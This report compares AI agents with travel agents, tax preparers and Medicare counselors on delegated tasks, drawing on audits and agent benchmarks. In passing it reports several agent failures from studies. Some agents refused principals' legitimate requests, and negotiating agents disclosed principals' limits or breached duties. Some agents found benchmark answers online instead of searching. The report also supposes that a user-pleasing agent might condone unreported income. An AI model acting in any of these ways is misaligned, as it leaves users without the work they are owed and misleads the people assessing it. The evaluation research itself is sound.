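# Measuring AI agents against human professional intermediaries on delegated tasks

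## Delegated tasks and the baselines an evaluation can use

People have long hired tax preparers, insurance brokers and estate agents to do tasks that they lack the time or knowledge to do well themselves. People now also delegate such tasks to AI agents, which are software systems that use a language model (the technology behind chatbots like ChatGPT) to take actions for a person, such as searching, filling in forms or booking. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) dates this change to late 2025, when better models let agents do much that they had failed at before. An evaluation can compare an agent's results with a correct answer fixed beforehand, with what the person would achieve without help, or with the work of a professional the person might have hired. An agent that does well against one of these baselines may do poorly against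 another.

Suppose an airline cancels the Friday-evening flight taking two parents and two children to a wedding on Saturday afternoon. The family needs four seats on a flight that lands by noon on Saturday, with a parent next to the younger child, and can spend up to $300 more. One parent could rebook alone, using the airline's app and waiting in its phone queue. The parent could instead call the travel agent who sold them the trip, who knows the fare rules and can use a booking system. A third option is to give the details to an AI agent, which searches for seats, enters the passengers' names and, if it has permission, pays.

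In each version the family is the principal, the party for whom someone does the task and who bears its result. The travel agent is an intermediary, a person or firm that is paid to act or advise for a principal in dealings with others. Lawyers use "agent" for humans too. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an authoritative summary of American common law on the subject, defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies the Restatement to AI systems. To avoid confusion, this report uses "intermediary" for the human and "AI agent" for the software.

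How much the family still has to do depends on the design of the AI agent. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rank designs by the role left to the user, from an operator who makes the decisions to an observer who can only switch the system off. An approver, close to the observer's end of the ranking, signs off on consequential steps such as a payment. Approvers get fewer unwelcome surprises than observers but spend more time at the screen.

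Rebooking is also among the harder tasks to automate. In *Seeking Value*, a series sponsored by the consultancy Cognizant, Mills (2026) reports that Andrew Jordan, technology chief of the booking-systems company Travelport, considers unexpected disruptions the hardest part of servicing trips with AI. United now bars AI agents from booking or servicing tickets, according to Schlappig (2026) in *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"*. The airline cites security risks and possible breaches of federal rules, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*. A family with United tickets would have to rebook by telephone or through a travel agent.

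### Four baselines

The simplest way to score the task is against a fixed set of correct answers. Before the test, the evaluator works out which itineraries meet the family's conditions, and afterwards counts how often the AI agent books one of them. The count measures the agent's accuracy, but the evaluator can't tell from it whether that accuracy is good enough, because it doesn't show how anyone else would have done.

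The other baselines are alternatives to using the agent, and an evaluator can score them on the same scale. The user-alone baseline is the result the principal gets by doing the task without help. Comparing the agent with this baseline shows whether delegation helps this person. The professional baseline is the result the principal gets by giving the task to a human intermediary, and it shows whether the agent can replace a paid service. A third baseline is the result if nobody acts, which shows whether the task was worth doing at all.

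In an invented example, 40 of 100 such families reach the wedding in time if they accept whatever the airline assigns them, 60 if a parent phones the airline, 85 with a travel agent and 70 with the AI agent. Against the fixed answer, the AI agent scores 70 percent. It gets ten more families there than a parent's phone calls would and fifteen fewer than a travel agent would. Fees and time also affect the comparison. If the travel agent charges $150 and the AI agent $5, some families would sensibly accept the AI agent's lower success rate. A parent who phones the airline spends three hours in the queue.

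Doing nothing can be a strong baseline when a flight is disrupted, because the airline may rebook or refund passengers anyway. After a cancellation, the airline tries to rebook passengers on another of its own flights for free, though this can take days at peak times, according to *New Rule Requires Airlines to Provide Automatic Refunds*, a guide on the consumer site Checkbook. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Refunds and Other Consumer Protections* (2024) required airlines to refund the fare automatically when they cancel a flight and the passenger is not offered an alternative or declines one. Since 2023, American Airlines has also used software that predicts which passengers will miss a connection and moves them to another flight in advance. American credits the software with cutting the average delay to a customer's final destination by 25 percent, according to *Since when does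 an airline change your itinerary without asking?* (Elliott, 2026). The predictions are sometimes wrong, and one passenger spent part of a long wait on the tarmac calling the airline to restore her original booking. Even so, an AI agent that does no better than the airline's own software adds nothing for passengers, whatever its success rate.

### Competence, loyalty and answerability

The family wants competence, loyalty and answerability from a helper. Competence here means getting four seats that land by noon. Loyalty means that the helper picks what is best for the family even when another choice would pay the helper more, stays within the permission the family gave, and keeps its private information private. Answerability means that the helper reports truthfully what it did and that someone corrects or pays for a mistake, such as booking the wrong Saturday. A travel agent who earns a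 bonus from one airline has a conflict of interest, meaning that the intermediary gains from a choice that is worse for the principal. Moving the family to that airline to earn the bonus is called steering. The company behind an AI agent has the same conflict if a booking site pays it for sales.

Agency law has long made these wants into legal duties. Kolt explains that an agent must make a reasonable effort to give the principal facts the principal would want, act only within the authority granted, and interpret instructions by reasonably inferring what the principal wants, which sometimes means asking. The principal needs these protections because the agent knows more about its own ability before the job and its own conduct afterwards, and the more closely the principal watches, the less delegation saves.

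A task-success score measures only competence. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks, 21,730 runs in all, and then used language models to search the logs for behaviour the scores had missed. They found agents booking flights with the wrong credit card. They also point out that web-agent benchmarks give the same score of zero to an agent that declines to answer and one that leaks the user's credit card details online while trying, although a refusal wastes a few minutes of the user's time and a leak may lead to weeks of argument with the bank.

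An evaluation that counts only completed deals can also score an agreement as a success when it breaches a duty to the principal. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 models that negotiated for a simulated principal over matters such as refunds, bills and deposits. Each model knew the worst terms the principal would accept, held some private facts, and had to ask before taking certain steps. The counterparty followed fixed rules, and once it learned the principal's limit, it offered exactly that and held there. A careful rule-based agent that never disclosed the limit secured on average 70 percent of the attainable gain. The same agent secured none of the gain when one added sentence disclosed the limit. Across the 17 models, 48 percent of the agreements breached at least one duty to the principal, with a range from 18 to 96 percent.

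Liu tested only open-weight models, with their reasoning turned off or set low, against an opponent deliberately made harsher than today's language models would be. The 48 percent figure is therefore not an estimate for the leading commercial agents. The deal count is still useful for comparing models, since it ranked them in much the same order as Liu's stricter measure, but it can't be used to judge whether a particular deal was good.

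Part of the problem is that most agent benchmarks include no one the agent could favor over its principal. Li and Shi (2026) observe in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* that the agent usually serves the person it is talking to, and no outsider has opposing interests. They built a test with such an outsider and ran 13 models through it. Nine failed the principal in under 20 percent of runs. Three failed in more than half, mostly because they refused the principal's legitimate requests, so an agent can guard secrets very well and still be a bad delegate.

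Logs can be used to measure very little of an agent's answerability. A log can show whether the agent reported its actions truthfully, but whether the family gets its money back after a wrong booking depends on the contracts, insurance and law that apply to the agent. Two agents with identical transcripts can therefore differ completely in answerability.

### Mystery-shopping audits

Human intermediaries are hard to measure because clients are poor judges of their work. A client who could reliably tell good tax advice from bad would have less need for an adviser. Most of the evidence on intermediaries therefore comes from mystery-shopping audits, in which trained testers pose as clients, using a fixed script with known correct answers.

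To audit travel agencies, researchers could write up the cancelled flight as a case, with the same family, budget and deadline every time, and establish which itineraries qualify at that hour. They would choose agencies at random and train testers to volunteer the same facts in the same order. Each tester would phone an agency and, straight after the call, record what it recommended, what it charged and whether it asked when the family had to arrive. Because the agency would believe the tester was an ordinary customer, the researchers would see its ordinary conduct. To test for steering, they would give half the testers a case in which the best itinerary earns the agency a commission, and the other half an otherwise identical case in which it earns none. If the advice is worse without the commission, ignorance of fares cannot explain the difference.

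Audits capture advice better than execution because testers often stop short of paying. Testers are also new clients with clear-cut problems, since researchers need a correct answer to mark against. Every visit costs money, which keeps samples small. Researchers learn little about answerability unless the script includes a return visit to complain. They can run an AI agent through the same script hundreds of times at modest cost, so the human side of any comparison is likely to be more expensive.

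### What agent benchmarks compare with

Most tests of AI agents measure only the agent. Feng and colleagues describe accuracy on multi-step tasks as the dominant way of evaluating agents, and *AssistantBench* is an especially good example because its tasks are realistic. To build it, Yoran, Amouyal and colleagues (2024) asked 18 people for web searches they had recently needed to do that took at least several minutes. Crowdworkers then wrote variations, and 35 specialists in various fields added searches from their working lives. This produced 214 tasks, such as finding an early-morning fitness class in New York, each with a stored answer.

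The scoring is automatic. A text answer earns credit for the words it shares with the stored one. A numerical answer earns

score = max{0, 1 − log₁₀(larger number ÷ smaller number)}

so that an exact figure scores 1 and a figure ten times too high or too low scores 0. By this formula an agent that reports a fare of $500 for a ticket that costs $1,000 earns 0.70. As a way of tracking progress in web search that is reasonable. A family with $300 to spare would see it differently.

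The need for a stored answer also limits which tasks an evaluation can include. Yoran and colleagues left out questions whose answers change quickly, such as a request for concert tickets still on sale for under $100. Rebooking a cancelled flight has the same problem, because seats can be taken during the search.

In 2024 no system scored much above 26 out of 100 on *AssistantBench*. OpenAI's o3 leads Princeton's leaderboard, which uses 33 of the tasks, with 38.81 percent, but the newest model listed dates from September 2025, so the results describe a past generation of agents. The lack of a human baseline matters more here. People had found an answer to every task, because contributors had to supply one, but the benchmark doesn't measure how often a person in a hurry would find it. The scores are also an imperfect measure of competence, because Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in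 which agents had located the benchmark's stored answers online, and some agents did better by guessing from common patterns than by searching.

When evaluators do include people, they are often neither the user nor the professional. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models can build AI agents, notes that non-AI baselines are rare and supplies one in which two people attempted each task, with a soft limit of four hours. The AI system trailed the better of the two on most tasks. These people could use an AI coding assistant, which shows how hard it has become to define "without help". A parent alone with a phone may well consult a chatbot, and an evaluator has to decide whether the user-alone baseline allows it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a different group, a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That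 makes sense for measuring general ability, but the average adult would not be the one rebooking this family's flight.

### The professional or the user

The choice of baseline is disputed. One view is that an AI agent should be measured against a professional, because it takes over the professional's role. Li and Shi list products that already deal with outsiders for a user, including one from Pine AI, Li's own company, that handles bill negotiations and complaints by phone. A user who gives an agent authority and private information depends on it much as a client depends on a broker, and cannot easily check its work. An agent that only had to beat an amateur could pass the test and still be worse than the service it replaces.

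Loyalty is another reason to compare agents with human intermediaries. People who rebook their own flights do not steer themselves towards a commission or spend their own money without permission. The user-alone baseline for such failures is therefore always zero, and only a comparison with human intermediaries shows what failure rate people already tolerate.

One objection to using a professional as the baseline is that most people would never have hired one. Pattison and colleagues expect that agents could give ordinary users the kinds of help, from brokers to personal assistants, that now go mainly to the wealthy. If they are right, a test against a good travel agent compares the AI agent with a service its typical user would not have bought, and an agent well short of the professional standard could still leave that user much better off. They argue about what agents could do but don't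 count how many people now go without help, and that share surely differs between tax returns and cancelled flights. The help available can also change within a single task. A family that booked through an agency can call it at three in the afternoon, but at eleven at night, when the office is shut, they have only the phone queue, the AI agent and whatever seats the airline has assigned.

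## Tax returns: error rates of paid preparers, taxpayers and AI agents

More than 85 million American taxpayers, or 57 percent, used a paid preparer in fiscal year 2024, according to *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). An AI agent that prepares returns will therefore often replace a paid preparer, which makes paid preparers a realistic baseline. Their qualifications vary widely, however. In most states anyone can prepare returns for money, whatever their education or experience. Of the roughly 870,000 people registered as preparers for 2025, about 60 percent had no credentials.

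A preparer must gather the relevant facts about a taxpayer, decide how the law treats those facts and calculate the result. Software does the calculation for most preparers and for many people who prepare their own returns, so most remaining errors involve facts or law.

### Undercover visits to preparers

For *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (2014), GAO investigators posed as customers in early 2014 at 19 randomly chosen offices of tax-preparation chains in one metropolitan area. In ten visits they played a waitress who had not reported her cash tips to her employer. She was a single mother of two, and only one of her children lived with her. In the other nine they played a married mechanic with three children, a mutual fund and income from side jobs. GAO had worked out beforehand, with help from the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation, that the correct refund was $3,804 for the waitress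 and $2,351 for the mechanic.

Only 2 of the 19 preparers calculated the correct refund, counting one whose $1 error GAO attributed to rounding. The other 17 ranged from understating the refund by $52 to overstating it by $3,718. Eight of the 19, including those two, came within $100 of the correct amount, and the remaining 11 all overstated the refund by at least $654.

Nearly all the large errors came from two mistakes. Leaving out the waitress's tips raised her refund by $654. The $3,718 errors came from three preparers who left out the tips and also claimed both children for the Earned Income Tax Credit, a federal payment to low-income workers that is larger for those with children. Leaving out the mechanic's side income made his income look low enough for the same credit. In all, 12 of the 19 preparers omitted income of this kind, which better arithmetic would not have prevented. Two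 preparers showed the mechanic what his refund would be with and without the side income, and then left it out.

The preparers did much better on some lines than on others. All but one chose correctly between itemizing and taking the standard deduction, but only 4 of 19 got total income right. A high fee did not guarantee a correct return. Fees for the waitress's returns ranged from $160 to $408, and the only correct one cost $260.

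GAO had run much the same test eight years earlier, with a plumber and a shop worker as the customers. *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (GAO, 2006) also reported 2 correct refunds out of 19, and both of those returns contained other mistakes that did not change the total. Twelve returns overstated the refund and five understated it, one by about $1,700 because the preparer failed to itemize deductions and chose the wrong education benefit.

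There were also failures of loyalty in the 2006 visits. Some preparers offered loans against the refund without calling them loans, and one of these carried an annual rate of between about 380 and 470 percent. Another preparer filed a return electronically without the required signed form, after the customer had said they wanted to mail it. An evaluator who looked only at refund amounts would have missed this unauthorised action.

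Two of the 19 visits produced the correct refund. If the offices were independent draws from a large population, the exact 95 percent interval for the share that would get the refund right is about 1 to 33 percent. The visits are therefore good evidence that most such offices would have got the two test cases wrong, but they are too few to distinguish a success rate of 5 percent from one of 30 percent. Pooling the 2006 and 2014 visits gives 4 correct returns out of 38 and an interval of about 3 to 25 percent, if they can be treated as a single sample.

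Even these intervals are too narrow, because each study used only two characters and because offices of the same chain share training and software, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. GAO warned against generalizing to the whole industry, and its investigators visited no law firms, accounting firms or single-office businesses.

A more recent audit covered the small businesses that GAO had left out. The Center for Taxpayer Rights, a nonprofit, sent testers to preparers in Alabama, Arizona, New Jersey, North Carolina, Oregon and Texas during the 2025 filing season and published the results in March 2026. The testers made 53 visits, mostly to small independent preparers, according to Accounting Today's *Mystery shoppers find widespread problems at tax preparers*. The study tested only preparers without credentials, so its results don't cover accountants.

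Testers obtained only 25 returns, across three scenarios. Leddy reports in *New Report Fuels Calls to Regulate Uncredentialed Tax Preparers* that 9 of 11 returns were wrong in the first, where unmarried parents who lived together each claimed one of their children. All eight returns were wrong in the second, where a sole proprietor had cash income. Preparers invented deductions, omitted the cash and improperly claimed home-office expenses. The remaining six returns were for a household of two adults and a young child. Accounting Today reports that all six listed the child under the wrong category of dependent and therefore claimed credits incorrectly. In total, 2 of the 25 returns (8 percent) were correct, which is close to GAO's figure.

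The refusals make that 8 percent hard to interpret. Preparers who refused typically did so because the tester had no Social Security card for a child, and some of them may have been the more careful ones. If so, the 25 returns come disproportionately from careless preparers. Clients got a correct return in only 2 of 53 visits, or about 4 percent. An evaluator of AI agents must also decide how to count an agent's refusal to finish a return without a document, and should report refusals separately.

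### Audits of real returns

The main evidence comparing paid preparers with taxpayers who prepare their own returns comes from the National Research Program, in which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a random sample of real returns. Undercover visits don't measure how well the same customers would have done alone. Using the program's data for tax years 2006 to 2009, GAO estimated that 60 percent of returns from paid preparers contained an error that changed the tax or refund, compared with 50 percent of self-prepared returns. The median extra tax due was also higher for preparers' clients, at $354 compared with $169.

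Taken at face value, these figures mean that hiring a preparer makes a return worse. But the two groups bring different returns. Suppose that simple returns contain errors 40 percent of the time and complicated ones 65 percent of the time, whoever prepares them. If 80 percent of preparers' clients have complicated returns, and only 40 percent of people who file alone do, the error rates are:

preparers: 0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 40% = 60%

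taxpayers alone: 0.4 × 65% + 0.6 × 40% = 50%

These invented figures reproduce the whole gap with preparers exactly as accurate as taxpayers.

Real taxpayers probably did not sort themselves so sharply. In tax year 2011, paid preparers completed 63 percent of full Form 1040s, 50 percent of the shorter 1040A and 41 percent of the simplest form, the 1040EZ. They completed 56 percent of all returns, so full forms were at most about 20 percentage points more common among their clients than among people filing alone. The type of form could explain the whole gap only if errors were around 50 percentage points more common on the full form, which is hard to believe. Still, the type of form is a crude measure of difficulty, because a Form 1040 for someone with a small business is much harder than one for someone with a salary and a mortgage.

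Income doesn't explain the gap either. In the audits for tax year 2001, where the error rates were 56 percent for paid preparers and 47 percent for taxpayers, GAO found a statistically significant difference in every income group it studied up to $80,000. Two other explanations are harder to rule out. Preparers depend on what clients disclose, so some of the errors are the client's fault. And people who want to overclaim may look for a preparer who will let them.

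DeBacker, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Seeking Professional Help*, tried to remove this kind of selection with data from about 135,000 random IRS audits. Among filers who had taxable income, the average was $58,790 for preparers' clients and $38,666 for everyone else, according to slides by DeBacker (2020). Because people are more likely to hire a preparer when their neighbors do, the researchers compared ZIP codes with high and low preparer use. If the local rate of preparer use affects compliance only by changing who hires a preparer, the comparison isolates the preparers' own effect. The researchers concluded that preparers increase the underreporting of income by roughly $3,900 per return.

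That is the best evidence that selection does not explain the whole gap. Its weakness is the assumption about neighbors. GAO suggested in 2006 that clients who hear that side income need not be reported may tell friends and neighbors. If they do, people who live near preparers' clients will comply less even when they file alone, and the method will overstate the effect of hiring a preparer. ZIP codes with many preparers may also have more cash businesses.

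Underreporting is also a different failure from incompetence, because a client who wants a large refund may be pleased with a preparer who omits cash income, unless the return is audited. An AI agent that reports everything correctly would look worse than that preparer on refund size but better on accuracy, so an evaluator has to determine the correct return before comparing them.

### Credentials and penalties

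An evaluator who wants a professional baseline also has to choose which type of preparer to use. Certified public accountants (CPAs) and attorneys hold state licences. Enrolled agents, who are human tax specialists, generally pass a three-part IRS examination. All other paid preparers are unenrolled. In 2011 the IRS began trying to require tests and continuing education for unenrolled preparers, but an appeals court ruled in 2014 that it lacked the authority, and Congress had not granted that authority as of February 2026.

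The audits for tax years 2009 to 2011 allow a comparison by credential. For each credit, GAO's *Refundable Tax Credits* divided the dollars taxpayers wrongly claimed by the total they claimed. The table gives the results to the nearest percent, with 95 percent intervals in brackets. The last column covers a credit for college costs.

| Who prepared the return | Earned Income Tax Credit | Child Tax Credit | American Opportunity Tax Credit |
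|---|---|---|---|
| Unenrolled preparer | 34 (31–36) | 17 (15–20) | 45 (37–51) |
| Enrolled preparer | 27 (21–33) | 10 (7–13) | 25 (15–35) |
| CPA | 28 (22–33) | 5 (4–7) | 12 (8–15) |
| Volunteer in an IRS program | 16 (10–23) | 8 (3–15) | 15 (4–33) |
| Taxpayer alone | 28 (25–30) | 10 (8–12) | 23 (19–26) |

Unenrolled preparers had higher error rates than taxpayers who prepared their own returns on all three credits. CPAs had about half the taxpayers' error rate on the child and college credits, but no measurable advantage on the Earned Income Tax Credit. An AI agent with a 20 percent error rate on the college credit would have had a much lower error rate than the unenrolled preparers but a higher one than the CPAs.

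Counting returns instead of dollars narrows some of these differences. The Tax Foundation notes that paid preparers and taxpayers did not differ significantly in how often they overclaimed the Earned Income Tax Credit. The Congressional Research Service's *The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC)* gives the underlying IRS estimates for 2006 to 2008 as ranges from low to high. Unenrolled preparers overclaimed on 49 to 54 percent of returns claiming the credit, CPAs on 47 to 49 percent and taxpayers alone on 39 to 47 percent. The national chains, which did badly in GAO's visits, overclaimed on 35 to 44 percent. The two findings are compatible because GAO's characters had the kinds of side income and family arrangements that cause errors, while many real clients of the chains do not. The IRS cautions that its figures don't measure the ability or honesty of each type of preparer, since clients choose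 whom to hire.

Results from Oregon suggest that standards for preparers may improve accuracy. The state requires preparers to complete tax courses and pass an examination. GAO found that in tax year 2001 the odds that an Oregon preparer's return was accurate were 72 percent higher than for a comparable return elsewhere. If half of the comparable returns were accurate, 63 percent of the Oregon returns would be. Returns from California, which required courses but no state examination, were less accurate than those from the rest of the country, so other features of Oregon may partly explain its result.

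Penalties on preparers give clients limited protection. For returns filed in 2026, a preparer who understates a client's tax by taking an unreasonable position owes $1,000 or half the income from preparing the return, whichever is greater, and one who fails to sign a return owes $65. By January 2025 the IRS had assessed $66.5 million in civil penalties on uncredentialed preparers and collected $12.5 million of it, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Uncredentialed tax preparer errors included fictitious deductions, review shows*. The penalties go to the government, and the taxpayer remains legally responsible for everything on the return, presumably even if an AI agent prepared it.

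### Tests of AI agents

Early testing compared AI with software. *TaxCalcBench* (2025), to its creators' knowledge the first AI benchmark for calculating tax returns, took its data from the testing of Column Tax's commercial tax engine. A tax engine is a program that applies hand-coded tax rules, so the same inputs always produce the same return. A language model can at best match the engine in this comparison. The engine is a sensible baseline for calculation because a taxpayer who already has the right inputs has no reason to accept a less reliable calculator.

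The engine is also dependable in a way that a single accuracy score does not capture. *TaxCalcBench* measures this dependability with two metrics borrowed from other benchmarks. Pass@k counts a case as solved if any of k attempts is correct, while pass^k counts it only if all of them are. If a model has an 80 percent chance of getting a return right on each of three independent attempts, at least one attempt will be right 99 percent of the time, but all three will be right only 51 percent of the time. A taxpayer files one return and usually can't tell a good attempt from a bad one, so pass^k is closer to what matters.

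Like a human preparer, an agent can collect the facts and pass them to a tax engine instead of doing the arithmetic itself. *Law And Order* (2026) explores another way to combine the two, called autoformalization, in which a language model translates tax law into formal code.

DAPLab's *TaxLab*, a benchmark from a laboratory at Columbia University, tests whether a preparer asks the client for necessary facts, such as where a child lives. Tax engines and tests of calculation don't show this. TaxLab is built on 3,142 rules covering 63 federal income tax issues. Each rule determines one field on a tax form and cites its official source, and a CPA checked every rule against that source. The CPA then designed ten cases, and a language model generated taxpayer facts to exercise a broad range of the rules. Running the rules on each case produced the correct return. The finished benchmark has 55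 invented taxpayers for tax year 2025, all reviewed by a CPA.

*TaxLab* starts each case by giving the agent some of the taxpayer's facts, a fixed collection of IRS guidance, an empty workbook of tax forms and tools for editing it. To get the remaining facts, the agent has to question a simulated taxpayer, a program that answers only the specific question asked. If GAO's waitress were one of the cases, the agent might start with her wage statement and the names of both children, and would learn that one child lives elsewhere only by asking. The agent has 30 minutes to finish each case.

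DAPLab scores the completed return in three ways. Final return accuracy is the share of cases with the correct final result on Form 1040. Compliance field accuracy is the share of fields chosen by a CPA as important that are correct. Perfect filing accuracy is the share of cases in which all those fields are correct, and it is by far the hardest to score well on. If each return had ten such fields and the agent had an independent 92 percent chance of getting each one right, fewer than half of its returns would be perfect.

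Of the nine models tested, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest on perfect filings, at 64.0 percent. Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest on final returns, at 81.8 percent, and on fields, at 91.9 percent. The results are recent, since Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September 2026. DAPLab has not yet released the cases for others to run on later models.

The gap between the final-return and perfect-filing scores matters to a taxpayer because a return can show the right refund and still contain a wrong entry that causes trouble later. GAO's 2006 preparers would probably have scored zero out of 19 for perfect filing, because both returns with correct refunds contained other mistakes.

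The strongest models' remaining errors were concentrated in a few areas. Opus 5.5 made errors on the deduction for medical and dental expenses at 5.2 times its average rate. A company that knows where its agent is weak can send returns involving those areas to a human, which is much harder to arrange for the weaknesses of one preparer in one office. Access to the IRS documents raised the perfect-filing score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 7.3 percentage points, so an agent's score also depends partly on what the evaluator lets it read.

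### Comparing 81.8 percent with 2 of 19

The best agent and the preparers took different tests, so their results of 81.8 percent and 10.5 percent (2 out of 19) do not show that agents are nearly eight times as accurate. Chance is a smaller concern. If 81.8 percent stands for 45 of the 55 cases, its exact 95 percent interval runs from about 69 to 91 percent, far above the preparers' upper limit of 33 percent.

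GAO used two taxpayers and *TaxLab* used 55. Both of GAO's taxpayers had side income, and so many preparers made mistakes on it that this alone lowered the overall score. An agent's score could be affected in the same way. Opus 5.5 would have looked much worse if *TaxLab* had consisted of two taxpayers with large medical bills. GAO chose its cases to cover common tax issues and *TaxLab* chose its cases to cover as many rules as possible, and neither set reflects how often each situation occurs among real taxpayers.

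The agents had some advantages. They received many facts in writing, and the simulated taxpayer answered whatever they asked. The preparers had to get facts by interviewing a person, and may have believed that the person would be happier with a larger refund. The comparison also favors the agents because 81.8 percent is the best result among nine models, while 10.5 percent is the average of 19 offices. This difference is partly a real benefit of agents, since a taxpayer can choose the best model from a published list but can't easily find the best preparer in town.

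Other differences favored the preparers. The waitress and the mechanic were fairly ordinary taxpayers, and the investigators posing as them mentioned the tips and side income without being asked. Most of the preparers who left that income off had therefore been told about it, whereas an agent in *TaxLab* can fail because it didn't ask.

The best current agents would probably beat the chain preparers of 2014 on GAO's two scripts, because the preparers' errors were elementary. Asking for missing facts would have prevented some of those errors, and *TaxLab* tests whether agents do this. But the prediction is a guess, since none of the published studies ran this comparison, and it does not extend to CPAs, whom neither GAO nor the Center for Taxpayer Rights visited. The comparison with taxpayers filing alone is even weaker. The 50 percent error rate for self-prepared returns comes from audits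 of real taxpayers 17 to 20 years ago, some of whom concealed income on purpose, and it does not separate people who used software from people who used paper.

### The same taxpayers for all three

A fair comparison would give preparers, taxpayers with software and AI agents the same cases. Researchers would write scripts in which different situations occur as often as they do on real returns, then add a few difficult scripts and score those separately. Each script would include the taxpayer's documents, the facts the taxpayer mentions unprompted and the facts they reveal only when asked. Before testing, tax experts would agree on the correct return and mark any line on which the law allows more than one answer. The Joint Committee on Taxation likewise cautioned GAO in 2006 that a preparer might reasonably disagree with the committee's staff on certain issues.

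Testers would take the scripts to randomly chosen chain offices, independent preparers, enrolled agents and CPAs, with enough visits to each group to detect a difference that would matter to a client. In at least some of the AI agents' runs, the same testers would type answers to the agent's questions, to check whether a simulated taxpayer is easier to deal with than a person. Each AI agent would do every script several times, both with and without access to a tax engine.

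The group filing alone is the hardest to set up, because participants have to pretend to be someone else. They would need a plain account of that person's year that includes irrelevant details and mentions that the older boy lives with his father and visits at weekends, since a sheet listing "one qualifying child" would give them the answer. They would then complete the return with ordinary tax software and receive a bonus for accuracy. Direct File, the IRS's free filing program, would have been a natural choice, but it ended in November 2025. Researchers would also have to record which participants consulted a chatbot.

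Graders would score every return without knowing who or what prepared it, checking whether the refund is exactly right, whether it falls within a stated tolerance, and whether each important field is correct. They would count overstated refunds, which can bring a penalty, separately from understated ones, which leave the client with less money than they were owed. The results should also include fees, hours and refusals. Even if a CPA who charges $400 and an agent that charges $20 made equally few errors, the client would still want to know whether either would help if the IRS sent a letter about the return.

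At least one script should have the client mention cash income and then ask whether it really has to be reported. In 2006, several preparers told GAO's investigators that reporting such income was up to the taxpayer, because the IRS would not otherwise know about it. An AI agent trained to please its users might give the same answer, but a simulated taxpayer that only responds to questions would not test for this.

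## Medicare plan advice: accuracy, and whether help can be reached at all

Medicare is the US government's health insurance program for people aged 65 and over and for some younger people with disabilities. Members can choose between two forms. Traditional Medicare pays for hospital care (Part A) and outpatient care (Part B). Its members can add a private drug plan (Part D) and a private Medigap policy, which helps cover the patient's share of costs under Parts A and B. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that replace this package. They often have lower premiums and extra benefits such as dental care, but give members a narrower choice of doctors.

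Suppose a woman about to turn 65 takes a cholesterol drug and wants to keep her doctor. There is a correct answer to whether a particular plan covers the drug, as there was for the waitress's tax refund. But whether she should pay more for traditional Medicare and a Medigap policy depends on her health, her savings and how much she minds surprise bills. Premiums for that combination average roughly $120 a month more, even with the cheapest Medigap policy, according to *Plan Recommendations in the Medicare Market* (Kallus and Shen, 2026).

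She also has more plans to compare than people had a few years ago. For 2019, the government dropped a rule that had limited near-duplicate plans, and the number of plans available to a typical member roughly doubled over the next six years, according to *Demand Estimation with Variable Choice Sets* (Baker and George, 2026).

People choosing a Medicare plan can get help from counselors or brokers. The State Health Insurance Assistance Program (SHIP) provides free counselors, some of them volunteers, who earn no sales commission. Brokers earn commissions from insurers for the people they enroll.

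### Calls to the free counselors

The best evidence on the counselors comes from a mystery-shopping audit that ran from September 2023 to August 2024. Dugan, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Medicare Information Provided by State Health Insurance Assistance Programs*, hired testers aged 55 and over to pose as people nearing 65. The audit used two scripts, one for someone eligible only for Medicare and one for a "dual eligible", who also has Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes.

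The testers made 306 attempts at 131 sites in 16 states and completed 184 of them. The other 39.9 percent failed. All 45 face-to-face visits succeeded, but only 139 of 261 phone attempts did. The most common failure was that the tester left contact details and heard nothing back after two attempts within two business days.

Dugan and colleagues sorted the answers into four groups. The table shows the percentage of answers in each group for some of the questions. Rows may not add up to 100 because of rounding and a few incomplete records.

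| Question | Accurate and complete | Accurate but incomplete | No substantive answer | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Medicare-only script (88 conversations)** | | | | |
| How do traditional Medicare and Medicare Advantage differ? | 6 | 89 | 6 | 0 |
| Is this doctor in this plan's network? | 26 | 0 | 65 | 9 |
| What is this plan's premium? | 19 | 48 | 22 | 9 |
| Does this plan cover Lipitor or its generic version? | 45 | 17 | 32 | 3 |
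| **Dual-eligible script (96 conversations)** | | | | |
| What are my options if I keep full Medicaid? | 24 | 48 | 20 | 8 |
| Will Medicaid pay my Medicare premiums and cost sharing? | 66 | 10 | 19 | 4 |
| Who covers long-term care? | 10 | 59 | 9 | 21 |

If incomplete answers count as accurate, accuracy ranged from 26.1 percent (23 of 88) on the doctor's network to 94.3 percent (83 of 88) on the difference between the two forms of Medicare, though only 5 of those 83 answers were complete. Most of the counselors who gave the right premium did not mention that the member must also pay the Part B premium.

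Averaged across the questions, only 6.7 percent of counselors' answers were incorrect. Another 18.1 percent had no substance, usually because the counselor told the tester to ask someone else. A client who gets no answer at least knows to keep looking, whereas most of the tax preparers GAO tested handed over an incorrect return.

Results on the network question depend heavily on the scoring. Most counselors told the tester to contact the plan, which earned no credit. But insurers' directories of doctors are often wrong, and Dugan and colleagues concede that this advice may help a person more than an answer copied from the directory. The reported share of incorrect answers, however, is probably too low, because the testers classified the answers themselves and may have missed small errors.

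The dual-eligible script produced the worst errors. One in five counselors suggested that Medicare covers long-term care or said that Medicaid does not, when Medicaid covers it for people who meet further conditions. Only 43 of 96 counselors mentioned the special Medicare Advantage plans for dual eligibles when asked about options in general, but 66 answered correctly when asked directly whether such plans existed locally. At least some counselors therefore knew about the plans, or could look them up, but did not mention them unprompted. A client who has never heard of these plans can't ask about them, so a test of any adviser should include open questions as well as direct ones.

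### Right answers per attempt

Those percentages describe conversations that took place. Someone who needs help also cares about the chance of getting a conversation at all:

right answers per attempt = share of attempts that reach a counselor × share of conversations with a right answer

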